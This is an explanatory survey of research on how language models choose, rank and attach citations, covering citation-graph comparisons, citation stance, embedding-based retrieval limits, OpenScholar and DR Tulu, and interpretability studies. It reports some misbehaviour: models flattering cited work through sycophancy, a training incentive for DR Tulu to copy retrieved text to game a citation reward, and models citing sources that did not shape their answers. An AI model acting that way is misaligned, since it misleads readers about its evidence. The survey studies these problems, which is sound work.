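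The researchers built a third graph as a baseline by shuffling the human references among focal papers in the same field. Each paper kept its number of references, and each field kept its mix of publication years and citation counts, but the works in a list no longer belonged together. Because so many of GPT-4o's suggestions didn't exist, its graphs were smaller than the others. The researchers removed references at random from the human and shuffled graphs until the sizes matched, since otherwise a program could have told the graphs apart by counting their points. They also dropped focal papers for which GPT-4o had produced no existing reference, which left 9,218 papers.

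They then described each graph by its number of links, its clustering and three measures of how central its points were. They trained a random forest, which classifies by taking a vote among many decision trees, on some of the graphs and tested it on others. Guessing would be right half the time. The random forest distinguished human lists from shuffled ones with 90% accuracy and GPT-4o's lists from shuffled ones with 93%, but its accuracy was only 61% when distinguishing human lists from GPT-4o's.

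Next, instead of the graph measures, the researchers trained the random forest on the summed embeddings of all the titles in each list, which raised its accuracy to 83%. Finally, they tried graph neural networks, which can use titles and links together. These networks combine the numbers attached to each point with those of its neighbours before classifying the whole graph. The researchers repeated the entire procedure with references from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

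| Method and information used | Human or GPT-4o? | Human or Claude Sonnet 4.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, graph structure | 61% | 54% |
| Random forest, title embeddings | 83% | 77% |
| Graph neural networks, graph structure | 52–58% | 50% |
| Graph neural networks, title embeddings | 93–94% | 94–95% |

From memory alone, GPT-4o named works that cite one another about as densely as the works in a real bibliography do, so it had learned a good deal about which works go together. The hidden-network picture predicts this density. But a scholar who chose every reference for the support it gave would also produce a densely linked list, because studies that bear on the same question tend to cite each other. We therefore can't tell from the links alone which way the references were chosen.

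A classifier can use embeddings to tell GPT-4o's references from human ones, even though Algaba and colleagues had found both equally similar to the focal paper. Similarity to the focal paper is a single number, while each embedding in this experiment had 3,072 numbers. Suppose a focal paper has the embedding (1, 0), a human reference (4, 3) and a model's reference (4, −3). Both references have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the focal paper, but only 0.28 to each other, because they lie on different sides of it. A classifier can learn which side the model's references tend to fall on.

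Mobini and colleagues confirmed that the accuracy depended on the titles' content, because it fell to chance when they replaced the embeddings with random numbers. Models also seem to share some of the features that distinguish their lists from human ones, since a random forest trained on GPT-4o's lists was still 72% accurate when tested on Claude's.

Nobody knows what the signature consists of. Mobini and colleagues suggest investigating recency, prestige and a leaning towards method or theory. Fame and short titles are also obvious candidates, given what Algaba and colleagues found in the same references. If the classifiers detect fame and short titles, a list could be easy to identify as a model's even though every work in it suits the paper. The 93% accuracy applies to whole lists, so it is no reason to suspect any one reference.

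One detail suggests that GPT-4o selected works more by subject than by whether the focal paper could have used them. About 6% of the real works it suggested appeared after that paper, so they could hardly have been sources for it. The prompt gave the paper's year but asked only for relevant works, and a later work can be relevant.

All of these comparisons use finished lists, so they can't show whether a model contains anything like a citation graph, even if the works it suggests are linked in the same way as the published literature. Finding out would require examining the model's internal state while it chooses references.

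### Citations in their sentences

Citations in a real paper serve a purpose in its argument, but none of the experiments so far gave the models such a purpose. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, came closer by having models fill gaps in real papers. They used 1,746 papers on natural language processing from three 2025 conferences, all made public after the six models' training data ended. They removed one citing sentence at a time, 63,944 in all, and gave the model the sentences just before and after the gap, the section heading, the paper's title, venue and year, and the number of works the missing sentence had cited. The model then wrote a replacement sentence and named that many works.

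Another model labelled each human and replacement sentence by its stance towards the cited work. A "supporting" citation presents the work as agreeing with the paper's claims or approach, a "contrasting" one presents it as a rival or as something to improve on or dispute, and a "mentioning" one gives background. The labelling model was not given the cited work, so the labels describe only the tone of the citing sentence, and a "supporting" citation can still be misaligned.

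Human authors' citations were 21% supporting, 19% contrasting and 60% neutral mentions. All six models had a smaller share of contrasting citations, ranging from 10.7% to 17.2%. Five had a larger share of supporting ones, with GPT-5.1 highest at 41%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed near the human level at 20%. GPT-5.1's additional supporting citations mostly replaced neutral mentions, which fell to about 45%.

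In one case, a paper on AI systems that collaborate with people discussed theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want. The human authors wrote that language models fail to put this ability to practical use, and cited a 2024 paper by Riemer and colleagues. GPT-5.1 filled the gap by writing that language models can show this ability, and cited a 2023 paper by Kosinski.

GPT-5.1's citation is probably not misaligned, because the title of Kosinski's paper says that theory of mind may have emerged in language models. In the original, however, a shortcoming of existing models gives a reason for building the citing paper's own system, which the next sentence introduces, and the replacement removes that reason. This is quite close to what Gallagher means by text that orbits its subject.

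The models wrote a supporting sentence where the human one was contrasting in 12.5% to 31.1% of cases, and did the reverse in only 3.6% to 7.6%. The labelling model might have labelled machine-written sentences as supporting too often, so three people also labelled a small sample of 77 gaps. By their majority vote, contrasting sentences fell from 26% in the originals to 18% in GPT-5.1's versions, and supporting ones rose from 37% to 55%.

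Association would explain part of this, since a criticism is about the same subject as the work it criticises, but it doesn't explain why the errors tend towards approval. Liu and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, the tendency of language models to be agreeable, may be involved, but they don't settle on a cause.

The models' choice of works varied with stance too. For supporting citations, DeepSeek-V3.2 chose papers with about 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors chose. For contrasting citations the gap was much smaller, and Qwen2.5-72B and Claude 3.5 Haiku picked slightly less-cited works than people did. Poor recall of obscure papers can't easily explain why the preference for highly cited papers depends on what the sentence says. The models again favoured works by smaller teams. Errors in long author lists are unlikely to be the reason, because Liu and colleagues matched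 these references without using author names.

When disagreeing with a work, people tended to cite recent papers. The models' contrasting citations were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the human ones. This is partly because the models' training data ends at a fixed date, but contrasting citations still showed the widest age gap when Liu and colleagues counted only works from before 2024. People also cited themselves or a direct co-author in 7% to 10% of cases, against at most 1.6% for any model. Without colleagues to favour, a model may include works the author would have missed, but it may also miss new results that the author would hear about from colleagues.

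Two neighbouring sentences may not be enough for a model to guess an author's criticism, so Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 with more context on about 600 gaps, a third of which had held contrasting sentences. Its share of contrasting citations stayed at 10% to 11% when it was given the full paragraph and the abstract. Live web search did not raise the share either, which was 10.9% from memory and 10.2% with search.

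## How search tools rank sources by similarity

Live search did not make GPT-5.1's citations more critical, but it does mean that a search system supplies the candidate sources. Many search systems choose these candidates by comparing embeddings, so at that step closeness does determine which sources are selected, as Rettberg supposed.

### From a question to ten passages

OpenScholar, a free research assistant from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a good example because its builders published the whole design. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenScholar* that they split 45 million open-access papers into 250-word blocks and added the paper's title to each, producing more than 230 million passages. An embedding model then turned each passage into a list of numbers, before anyone asked a question.

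When a user types a question, the system computes its embedding and fetches the 100 passages whose embeddings are nearest. Search tools commonly measure nearness by cosine similarity. Only the question has to go through the embedding model then, so the system can search a very large collection quickly.

OpenScholar adds results from a keyword search and a web search, and a second model re-ranks all the candidates. The language model receives the top ten passages, or five if the question is about a single paper. It drafts an answer with citations, writes up to three comments on the draft, revises it (sometimes after another search), and checks the citations against the passages.

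Some of the ranking rules favour well-known papers by design, regardless of how the language model was trained. The keyword search takes the ten most-cited results for each search term, and the re-ranking step adds a bonus for citation counts.

Which studies a search should return also depends on what the user types. The question "Does this drug lower blood pressure?" should bring up studies on both sides. But a writer who wants a reference for the sentence "This drug lowers blood pressure" needs a study that supports it, and a search for similar text may not distinguish studies that support the claim from studies that contradict it.

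### What "near" means

Developers train an embedding model on pairs of texts that they count as belonging together. Training moves the embeddings of paired texts closer together and pushes other embeddings apart, so what it means for two embeddings to be close depends on how the developers chose the pairs. Some developers pair questions with passages that people have labelled as relevant. Contriever, the model that Asai and colleagues adapted for OpenScholar, was trained by pairing pieces of the same document.

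For SPECTER, a model for scientific papers, a citation makes the pair. Cohan, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *SPECTER*, trained it on sets of three papers: a paper Q, a paper P⁺ that Q cites, and a paper P⁻ that Q does not cite. The training procedure tries to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

loss = max(d(Q, P⁺) − d(Q, P⁻) + 1, 0)

Here d is the straight-line distance between two embeddings. If the cited paper is at distance 2 and the uncited one is at 2.5, the loss is 2 − 2.5 + 1 = 0.5, and training adjusts the model to widen the gap. Once the uncited paper is at least 1 farther away than the cited one, the loss is zero and that set of papers has no further effect on training.

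Cohan and colleagues used about 684,000 of these sets. The model easily learns to place random papers far from Q, so for two of every five sets they chose a paper that Q does not cite but one of its references does. Such a paper is usually on a neighbouring subject, so the model has to learn finer differences to separate it from the papers Q cites.

SPECTER was then tested on whether it could recognise papers that are often cited together. For each of 1,000 papers, it had to rank up to five papers often cited alongside that one above 25 random papers, using only titles and abstracts. It scored 88.1 out of 100 on a standard ranking measure. SciBERT, the language model SPECTER was built on, scored 49.7 without the citation training, and random ranking scored 24.9. So "near" in SPECTER roughly means "likely to be cited together", although the training used only direct citations.

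This works well for finding things to read. When Cohan and colleagues tried SPECTER in a live recommendation service, users clicked on its suggestions 46.5% more often than on the existing system's. But the loss treats all citations alike, so it pulls a paper towards studies the paper refutes as well as those it relies on. About a fifth of the human citations that Liu and colleagues examined were contrasting.

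Adding author names to the title and abstract lowered SPECTER's average score by 12.7 points, slightly more than the 11.9 points it lost without the abstract. The similarity SPECTER measures is therefore different from the link between a surname and a subject that can mislead a model writing from memory.

### The blood-pressure example

A small invented example shows how a study that contradicts a claim can outrank one that supports it. Suppose the claim is that a certain drug lowers blood pressure in old people, and that an embedding has just four numbers, which stand for the drug, blood pressure, old age and the direction of the effect. (The numbers in real embeddings hardly ever have such tidy meanings.)

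| Text | Drug | Blood pressure | Old age | Direction | Similarity to claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A study finding the opposite | 3 | 3 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.978 |
| A supporting study in other terms | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.969 |

For the contradicting study, the dot product is 9 + 9 + 4 − 0.25 = 21.75. Both embeddings have length √22.25, so the similarity is 21.75/22.25, or 0.978. For the supporting study, the dot product is 6 + 9 + 2 + 0.25 = 17.25 and the embedding has length √14.25, so the similarity is 17.25/√(22.25 × 14.25), or 0.969. If the search returns only one study, the language model receives the contradicting one.

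The contradicting study ranks above the supporting study because it matches the claim on three large numbers and differs on one small one. If the direction numbers were 1 and −1 instead of 0.5 and −0.5, its similarity would drop to 0.913 while the supporting study's stayed at 0.969, and the order would reverse. So cosine similarity can reflect the direction of an effect, but only if training has given direction enough weight in the embedding, which experiments would have to test.

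### Negation

Most embedding models seem to give negation too little weight. *NevIR* (2023), a benchmark that tests search systems on negation, showed that the models used for the initial search do not account for it. Texts that affirm and deny the same thing share most of their words, and these models retrieve both.

Two years later, *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments, in which most models had ranked at or below chance. It added newer models and a second set of queries that ask to exclude something. Only two kinds of system did reasonably well on both tasks: re-rankers that process the query and document together, and language models that rank a whole list of candidates.

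This affects the test of reversing a claim and asking for references again. A tool that searches by embedding may return nearly the same list because the search ignored the "not", even if the language model would have detected it. The weakness comes at least partly from training, since *NevIR* also reports that models improve significantly when their training data includes negation.

### Short, early and literal

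In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) looked for other features that influence embedding-based search. They turned facts from a Wikipedia-based dataset into questions such as "Where was James Paul Maher born?". For each test, they made 250 pairs of documents that differed in one respect and compared the scores that several search models gave them.

The models scored a document higher when it opened with the answer sentence than when that sentence came at the end. They scored the answer sentence alone higher than the same sentence followed by the rest of the article. Documents also scored higher if they spelled a name exactly as the question did, or if they repeated the name. Most of the models scored a document with the answer higher than one without it, but this effect was often weaker than the others. The original version of Contriever tended to score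 documents without the answer higher.

The researchers then combined these features. One document repeated the name from the question and included a sentence that mentioned the name without giving the answer. The other contained the answer, with four sentences from an unrelated article on each side. For a question about who publishes the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the wrong document named the game three times and mentioned its mixed reviews. The right one named the publisher, Ubisoft, in the middle of a text about a Nigerian town.

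The models ranked the right document higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of the pairs. ReasonIR-8B, which is much larger than most of the others, had the best result.

These percentages come from documents that the team built to defeat the models, so they probably overstate the problem in ordinary use. Scientific papers seldom surround a result with unrelated text like the eight sentences about a Nigerian town, and a document that is mostly about something else arguably deserves a lower score. OpenScholar also uses equal blocks of 250 words, which should reduce the advantage of short documents. The single-feature tests are closer to ordinary use. They suggest that a passage that names the drug in its first line but reports no result could outrank one that gives the result in its last sentence.

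A poor ranking does not always produce a wrong answer, because the answer also depends on how the language model uses the documents it receives. When Fayyaz and colleagues gave GPT-4o the document with the answer, it was right 93.6% of the time. With the uninformative document, it was slightly less accurate than with no document, partly because it sometimes replied that the document did not provide the information. When the preferred document contained a planted false answer, accuracy fell well below the level with no document. These documents ranked above the correct ones in every pair.

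### How much one embedding can hold

Better training might cure these biases, but Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove that a search with one embedding per document has a limit that no training can remove. Suppose a collection has n documents, and for every possible set of k documents there should be some query that ranks exactly those k on top. The proof also requires a safety margin: each document in the set must score at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. The number d of numbers in each embedding must then satisfy

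d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents.

The proof is geometric. Each set needs its own query, which is an arrow of length 1. Weller and colleagues show that the margin forces the tips of any two of these arrows to be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ centered on the tips don't overlap. These balls all fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, the larger ball has (1 + 1/γ)^d times the volume of a small one, so there can be at most (1 + 1/γ)^d sets.

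When γ is 0.1, a typical value in practice, an embedding needs at least four numbers to handle pairs from 100 documents, because there are 4,950 possible pairs and log 4,950 / log 11 is about 3.5. It needs at least 425 numbers for sets of 100 from a million documents, and at least 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Most web-scale systems use embeddings with fewer than 1,000 numbers, while the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096.

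For short lists the bound is low, at only 71 numbers per vector for sets of ten from 100 million documents. The real requirement is higher. When the researchers left out language and adjusted the vectors directly to fit the right answers, 100 documents needed more than 18 numbers per vector to cover all pairs, while the bound was four.

LIMIT is a dataset for testing embedding models on actual text. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that a named person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?". Each question has two right answers, drawn from a group of 46 people who are paired in nearly every possible way. The best embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right documents into their top 100 results. In a version with only those 46 people's documents, no embedding model got 60% of the right ones into its top two.

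The theorem cannot fully explain this, because Weller and colleagues found that 12 numbers are enough to represent the 46-document version, and the models they tested had between 1,024 and 4,096. The way the models turn language into embeddings must also contribute. Training on similar questions hardly helped, which suggests that the models did not fail merely because the format was new to them.

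Writers do not need every possible combination of papers, and the theorem does not identify which combinations a given model will miss. LIMIT also tests only whether a search can match people to the things they like, which is far simpler than judging whether a finding supports a claim. The results are most worrying for a writer who connects two subjects that are rarely connected. The right sources for such a sentence form an unusual combination, and a search tool that cannot return it will return similar, more familiar papers instead.

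### What system builders add

Few research assistants rely on embeddings alone. Many also use keyword search, which scores documents by the query's own words. BM25, the standard method, scored almost perfectly on LIMIT. But when Weller and colleagues replaced words in the small version of LIMIT with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for the embedding model Qwen3. A keyword search could easily miss the supporting study in the blood-pressure example because that study uses other terms. Running both kinds of search finds some of the sources that either would miss alone.

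A re-ranker addresses the problem more directly. An embedding model has to compress a passage without the query, whereas a cross-encoder, the usual kind of re-ranker, takes the query and the passage as one text, so it can compare "lowers" in one with "raises" in the other. Weller and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, as a re-ranker. Given all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions at once, it answered every question correctly.

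In OpenScholar the re-ranker matters more for citations than any other part that Asai and colleagues tried removing. Their measure, citation F1, combines precision P, the share of citations that support their statement and are not superfluous, with recall R, the share of statements needing a source that have a supporting one:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On computer-science questions, removing the re-ranker lowered the score from 47.9 to 28.2 out of 100 for the version with their own 8-billion-parameter model, and from 39.5 to 22.9 for the version with GPT-4o.

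Re-rankers are slow because they must process every pair of query and passage, so they score only the candidates that the initial search has fetched. If that search fetches 100 candidates and the supporting study ranks 101st, the re-ranker can't recover it unless another search finds it. OpenScholar's re-ranker was also trained on relevance scores that another language model had assigned to passages for a given question. A passage with the opposite finding can be highly relevant to a question, so this training doesn't directly teach the re-ranker to identify support. *NevIR* concludes that cross-encoders are necessary for handling negation but not sufficient.

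Another safeguard is an entailment check, in which a program judges whether a passage implies the sentence that cites it. Tay warns that no such method is foolproof. OpenScholar's language model verifies the citations and adds a source where a claim lacks one. Removing this step lowered the score from 47.9 to 44.0 with the small model and from 39.5 to 30.6 with GPT-4o.

Giving the model more passages makes it more likely that the right one is among them, but it can also make the citations worse. As the number of passages rose towards 25, the citation F1 of Llama 3.1 8B without further training fell to about 10, while that of the OpenScholar model of the same size stayed at around 40.

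### OpenScholar's citations and its successor

Asai and colleagues compared several systems on questions that require more than one paper. These are the citation F1 scores from 2024:

| System | Computer science | Biomedicine | Neuroscience | Mixed fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from memory | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o with simple retrieval | 31.1 | 36.3 | 21.9 | 31.5 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 39.5 | 51.5 | 43.5 | 37.5 |
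| OpenScholar with its own 8B model | 47.9 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 42.8 |
| PaperQA2 | 48.0 | 56.7 | 56.0 | 47.2 |

Retrieval made a very large difference, and OpenScholar's additional steps improved on simple retrieval in every column. PaperQA2, which also runs on GPT-4o, cited slightly better than the small OpenScholar model in three of the four columns. According to *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, the PaperQA design also has a language model re-rank passages and follows citation links to find more papers.

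The score also falls when a statement has no citation or when its source is cited only in a neighboring sentence, so a score of 48 does not mean that 52% of the citations were misaligned. Asai and colleagues think the measure may therefore underestimate the true accuracy.

A February 2026 University of Washington news release on OpenScholar's publication in *Nature* reports that the tool cited sources as accurately as human experts did, and that 16 scientists preferred its answers to expert-written ones 51% of the time, or 70% when GPT-4o wrote OpenScholar's answers. These preferences are weak evidence that the cited papers supported the answers, because in a sample of 59 explanations the scientists gave for their choices, 29% mentioned coverage and only 9% mentioned citations. Some experts also complained that the papers OpenScholar cited were outdated or less relevant than more representative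 work.

Meiklejohn (2026) explains in *Science at LLM Speed* that retrieval supplies a passage outside the answer that can prove the answer wrong.

Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) names DR Tulu as the project that continues this work. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that chooses whether to search papers, search the web or open a page, up to ten times per question. The agent cites the specific snippet a statement is based on, while many commercial systems only link to a page.

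Part of DR Tulu's training rewarded citations that support the relevant claims. This created an incentive to copy retrieved text word for word, since a copied sentence always matches its source. The training method counters such tricks by adding new grading criteria during training, including penalties for bad habits seen in the model's answers.

DR Tulu scored 88.3 on an updated set of computer-science questions, compared with 79.6 for OpenAI's Deep Research. This score combines citation quality with answer content, so it can't be compared with OpenScholar's citation F1. On 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, Shao and colleagues separately measured the share of cited claims that the source's text fully supports. DR Tulu was competitive with much larger systems on this measure, although GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro with search gave more correct final answers.

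### When only the abstract is available

An agent can open the full text only if it has access. OpenScholar's own collection consists of open-access papers, but its keyword search returns abstracts, and its web search falls back on the abstract when a paper is not open. *Medea*, a 2026 research agent for finding medical treatments, also collects abstracts, then uses a language model to score each paper for topical relevance and type of study. DR Tulu may not receive the original wording of a page it opens, because another language model summarises long pages first.

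An abstract often gives a paper's main finding but may leave out details. Suppose the abstract of a drug trial reports that blood pressure fell on average, while a table inside the paper shows no change in patients over 75. The abstract would be rated very similar to a claim that the drug lowers blood pressure in people over 75, and a re-ranker would probably keep it. An entailment check could compare the claim only with the abstract, which doesn't mention the exception, so a careful check would be inconclusive.

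A search of abstracts can also miss the best evidence for a claim, which might be in a table of a paper whose abstract is about something else. Similarly, when a model without search named a real paper, Asai and colleagues judged the citation by the paper's abstract, so a reference whose evidence was in the body could have counted as unsupported. Their tests covered no social sciences, and they caution that the results may not apply to fields where access to papers is more restricted.

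## How a citation gets attached to a sentence

After a search, a language model may have ten numbered passages in its context window, and it has to choose which number to put after each sentence. The number is a token like any other, so the model predicts it from the preceding text. Even when the right passage is in the context window, the model can cite the one next to it.

Sometimes a sentence needs more than one source. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document says that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. If the model gives the correct date but cites only the report of the coup, the citation supports only part of the answer.

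### Citing before, during or after writing

A model can write its answer and the citations in one pass, or it can write the answer first and leave the citations to a later step. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) calls these generation-time and post-hoc citation. In the simplest post-hoc version, a program takes each finished sentence and searches for a document that matches it. The document may be excellent, but it cannot have influenced the sentence, because the sentence was written before the search.

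A third procedure selects quotations first and then writes sentences from them, as in "Attribute First, then Generate" (Slobodkin et al., 2024). The source is then more likely to shape the sentence, but a model that already has an answer in memory can still select a quotation to fit it.

Real systems can mix these procedures. Command R+, a model built by the company Cohere to answer questions from documents, first predicts which documents are relevant and which it should cite. It writes an answer without citations, then rewrites it with them. The model has read the documents by then, but it adds the citations to text it has already written.

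### Support without influence, and the reverse

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. This definition includes support in faithfulness, but it is clearer to keep support separate. In the library example, the survey shaped the claim but didn't support it. The second count of returned books did support the claim, although it had no effect on what was written.

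Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Germany, and one of its documents gives the answer as Berlin. The model may answer from its training and then cite the document because it matches the answer. This is post-rationalisation, even though the document does support the answer.

Post-rationalisation can also produce a misaligned citation. In another version of the Berlin example, Wallat and colleagues imagine a document that only praises the city's nightlife. A model that already has the answer and searches for the word "Berlin" might cite that document too.

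A model's finished answer doesn't show whether the claim that Berlin is the capital came from the documents it was given or from its training. To find out, researchers change the documents and ask the question again.

### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+ on real user questions that Wikipedia can answer, giving it five passages for each. They took a short phrase that the model had attached a citation to, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document. The phrase alone states no fact, so a model that cites the altered document for it is probably matching words.

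The planted phrase came up again in 63% to 70% of the new answers. In those answers, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random one, 55% if the model had already cited it for something else, and 57% if the model had rated it relevant but not cited it. The paper's abstract says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That figure covers only answers that repeated the planted phrase and documents the model had rated relevant but not cited, so it doesn't measure the share of the model's ordinary citations that are post-rationalised.

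In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

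Khan and Bhuyan also checked, as a control, how often the model cited the same passage without the planted words. When the model had already cited a passage for another sentence, it cited the altered version somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases. It cited the version without the planted words in every case, so the planted words don't explain the high rate. When they counted only citations for the claim in question, the rate was 11% to 20%.

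The main measure used passages that the search had returned but the model had not cited, so the control rate is zero. With the planted words added, the model cited these passages for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, but for only 2.9% on a fourth set based on other web pages.

These rates are far below 57%, partly because Wallat and colleagues left out the answers in which the phrase did not recur. But even if Command R+ never cited the altered document in those answers, its rate would be at least 36%. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the models, the prompts and the planted phrases.

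Khan and Bhuyan concede that once the words are in the passage, a model that cites it could instead be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The test also can't show where the model got the fact. It may have read about Ledger in the right passage both times and then attached the wrong number. The test does show that a few matching words can move a citation away from a source that supports the claim.

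### Changing the facts in the source

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether a model took a fact from its passages or from memory. They chose a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and its passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked again. A model that repeats the false number must have taken it from the passages, while one that still gives the original is relying on parametric memory.

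Across five sizes of Qwen2.5, the share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. It was 15.7% in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The rates depend on how implausible the false date is. For the largest Qwen model, the rate was 8.5% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years and 17.6% when they moved them by more than a century. In about a quarter of cases, this model's answer included the date from the passage, the date from memory, and an objection that the source seemed wrong.

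Most of the models cited sources about as often for answers from memory as for other answers. The four larger models attached a citation to 89% to 100% of their answers from memory. Because the researchers had removed the original date from every passage, the sources cited for these answers all contained different information. The same thing could happen outside the laboratory when a new paper corrects a figure that a model learned in training. The search would find the new paper, and the model might cite it for the old figure.

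However, a model can still follow a source even when it can produce the correct fact without it. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passage in 191 of those cases.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect answers given from memory with an entailment checker, but it did no better than chance. They attribute this to post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and then picks a source that agrees. Post-rationalisation does limit such checks, but it doesn't explain this result, because no passage in the experiment agreed with the remembered date. The checker missed contradictions, many of which a careful human reader would have caught. With Qwen2.5-7B, it even gave the remembered claims a higher average score than the others.

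### What happens inside the model

In all of these experiments, the researchers had to infer from the output how the model chose its citations. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internal calculations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to see what triggers a citation. They asked the model each of a set of short factual questions twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document said that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and the irrelevant document was a random statement of the same form and length. They told the model to cite the document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation.

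There was only one document to cite, so the experiment tests whether the model cites at all, not which source it picks. After writing "Kampala", the model can either open a bracket for a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. Van Dort and Heuss measured its preference as the difference between the scores it gave these two tokens.

They then used a method called activation patching. It copies the result of one internal calculation from one run into the other, to see how much the preference changes:

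score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Here "relevant" and "irrelevant" are the preferences in the two original runs, and "patched" is the preference after the copying. If the preference for a bracket is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after a patch, the score is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2), or 0.5, which means the patch restored half of the difference.

Llama has two main kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, while feed-forward layers process the information at each position and seem to hold much of what the model learned in training. Van Dort and Heuss found no single part that decides to cite. Many heads and layers contribute, in roughly three stages:

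- An early feed-forward layer processes the name "Uganda" in the document, and the model carries the result over to the same name in the question. The question is identical in both runs, but patching the model's internal state at that one word was enough to restore or break the citation.
- Heads and layers in the middle of the network, from about the tenth to the twentieth layer, add many small contributions. Disrupting one particular head removed over 60% of the model's preference for citing, but no single head could bring a citation about.
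- Later components collect these signals around the end of the answer and raise the score of the bracket compared with the full stop.

The model thus seems to cite when several conditions are met at once, and an important one is that the document and the question name the same thing. Van Dort and Heuss call this a shallow heuristic. They had expected the model's internal state at the answer word, "Kampala", to be crucial if the citation depended on how the model found the answer, but that state was not among the most decisive.

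This is the most direct evidence so far that a surface cue can trigger a citation, and it fits Rettberg's explanation well. But the design made this result likely, because the irrelevant documents were random facts about other subjects, so a matching name was nearly always enough to identify the relevant one. A harder test would include a document that mentions Uganda without naming its capital, to show whether the model only matches names or checks something more.

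Van Dort and Heuss also changed the model's behaviour by turning the components up or down. Multiplying the output of those that promote citing by 1.2 restored over 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. Reducing the output of the necessary components to 60% removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. Across the full set of questions, though, turning the components up produced more correct citations and slightly more unwanted ones, while turning them down reduced both. The components therefore control how readily the model cites more than they detect good evidence.

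On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, the model cited exactly the right documents in only 0.1% of 6,808 cases without intervention. Turning up the same components by the same factor of 1.2 also helped here, but the result was still very poor, at 2.4%.

Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the citation can be generated by a separate process that runs in parallel with the one that produces the answer. They acknowledge that they did not trace how the model finds the answer or test how much the two processes overlap, so this conclusion goes further than their evidence. Their method also identifies which components matter but not how they connect, and they leave open whether other models cite in the same way.

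*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) compared supported and unsupported citations in long reports by two Llama models, which worked from up to 15 documents at a time. In the 3-billion-parameter model, correct citations tended to occur when the attention heads and the feed-forward layers pushed the model's internal state in similar directions. In the 8-billion-parameter model, correct citations tended to occur when the two contributed more independently.

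In both models, the feed-forward layers changed the internal state more at correct citations than at wrong ones. Dassen and colleagues take this as evidence that wrong citations don't come simply from relying too much on memory. They suggest that a model may use memorized information to confirm the source text. The result is only a correlation, and another language model judged which citations were correct, but it is compatible with the altered dates. Memory may help when it agrees with the source and cause errors when it doesn't.

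### Asking for the exact passage

A document number leaves the reader to search the whole document for the evidence. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, had models follow each claim with the number of a document and a word-for-word quotation from it. They compared three ways of getting these quotations:

- The prompt asks for them, and nothing enforces the format.
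- A program restricts the model's choice of tokens during a quotation, so that it can write only text that appears in the document.
- The model quotes freely, and a program then replaces any inexact quotation with the closest matching text in the document it named.

The researchers call the last of these "posthoc", although the model still chooses the document while writing. For comparison, they used a method that writes the whole answer first and then attaches the most similar sentences from the documents.

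These are the results on ASQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The first two columns show how well the citations match the correct documents and passages, and the last shows how similar the embeddings of the claim and the quotation are. All scores are out of 100.

| Strategy | Right document | Right passage | Similarity to claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only (Qwen3-8B) | 33.9 | 12.8 | 56.6 |
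| Restricted tokens (Qwen3-8B) | 74.6 | 55.1 | 51.6 |
| Repaired quotations (Qwen3-8B) | 81.0 | 61.9 | 52.2 |
| Answer first, then search (Gemma-3-12B) | 93.7 | 75.1 | 42.9 |

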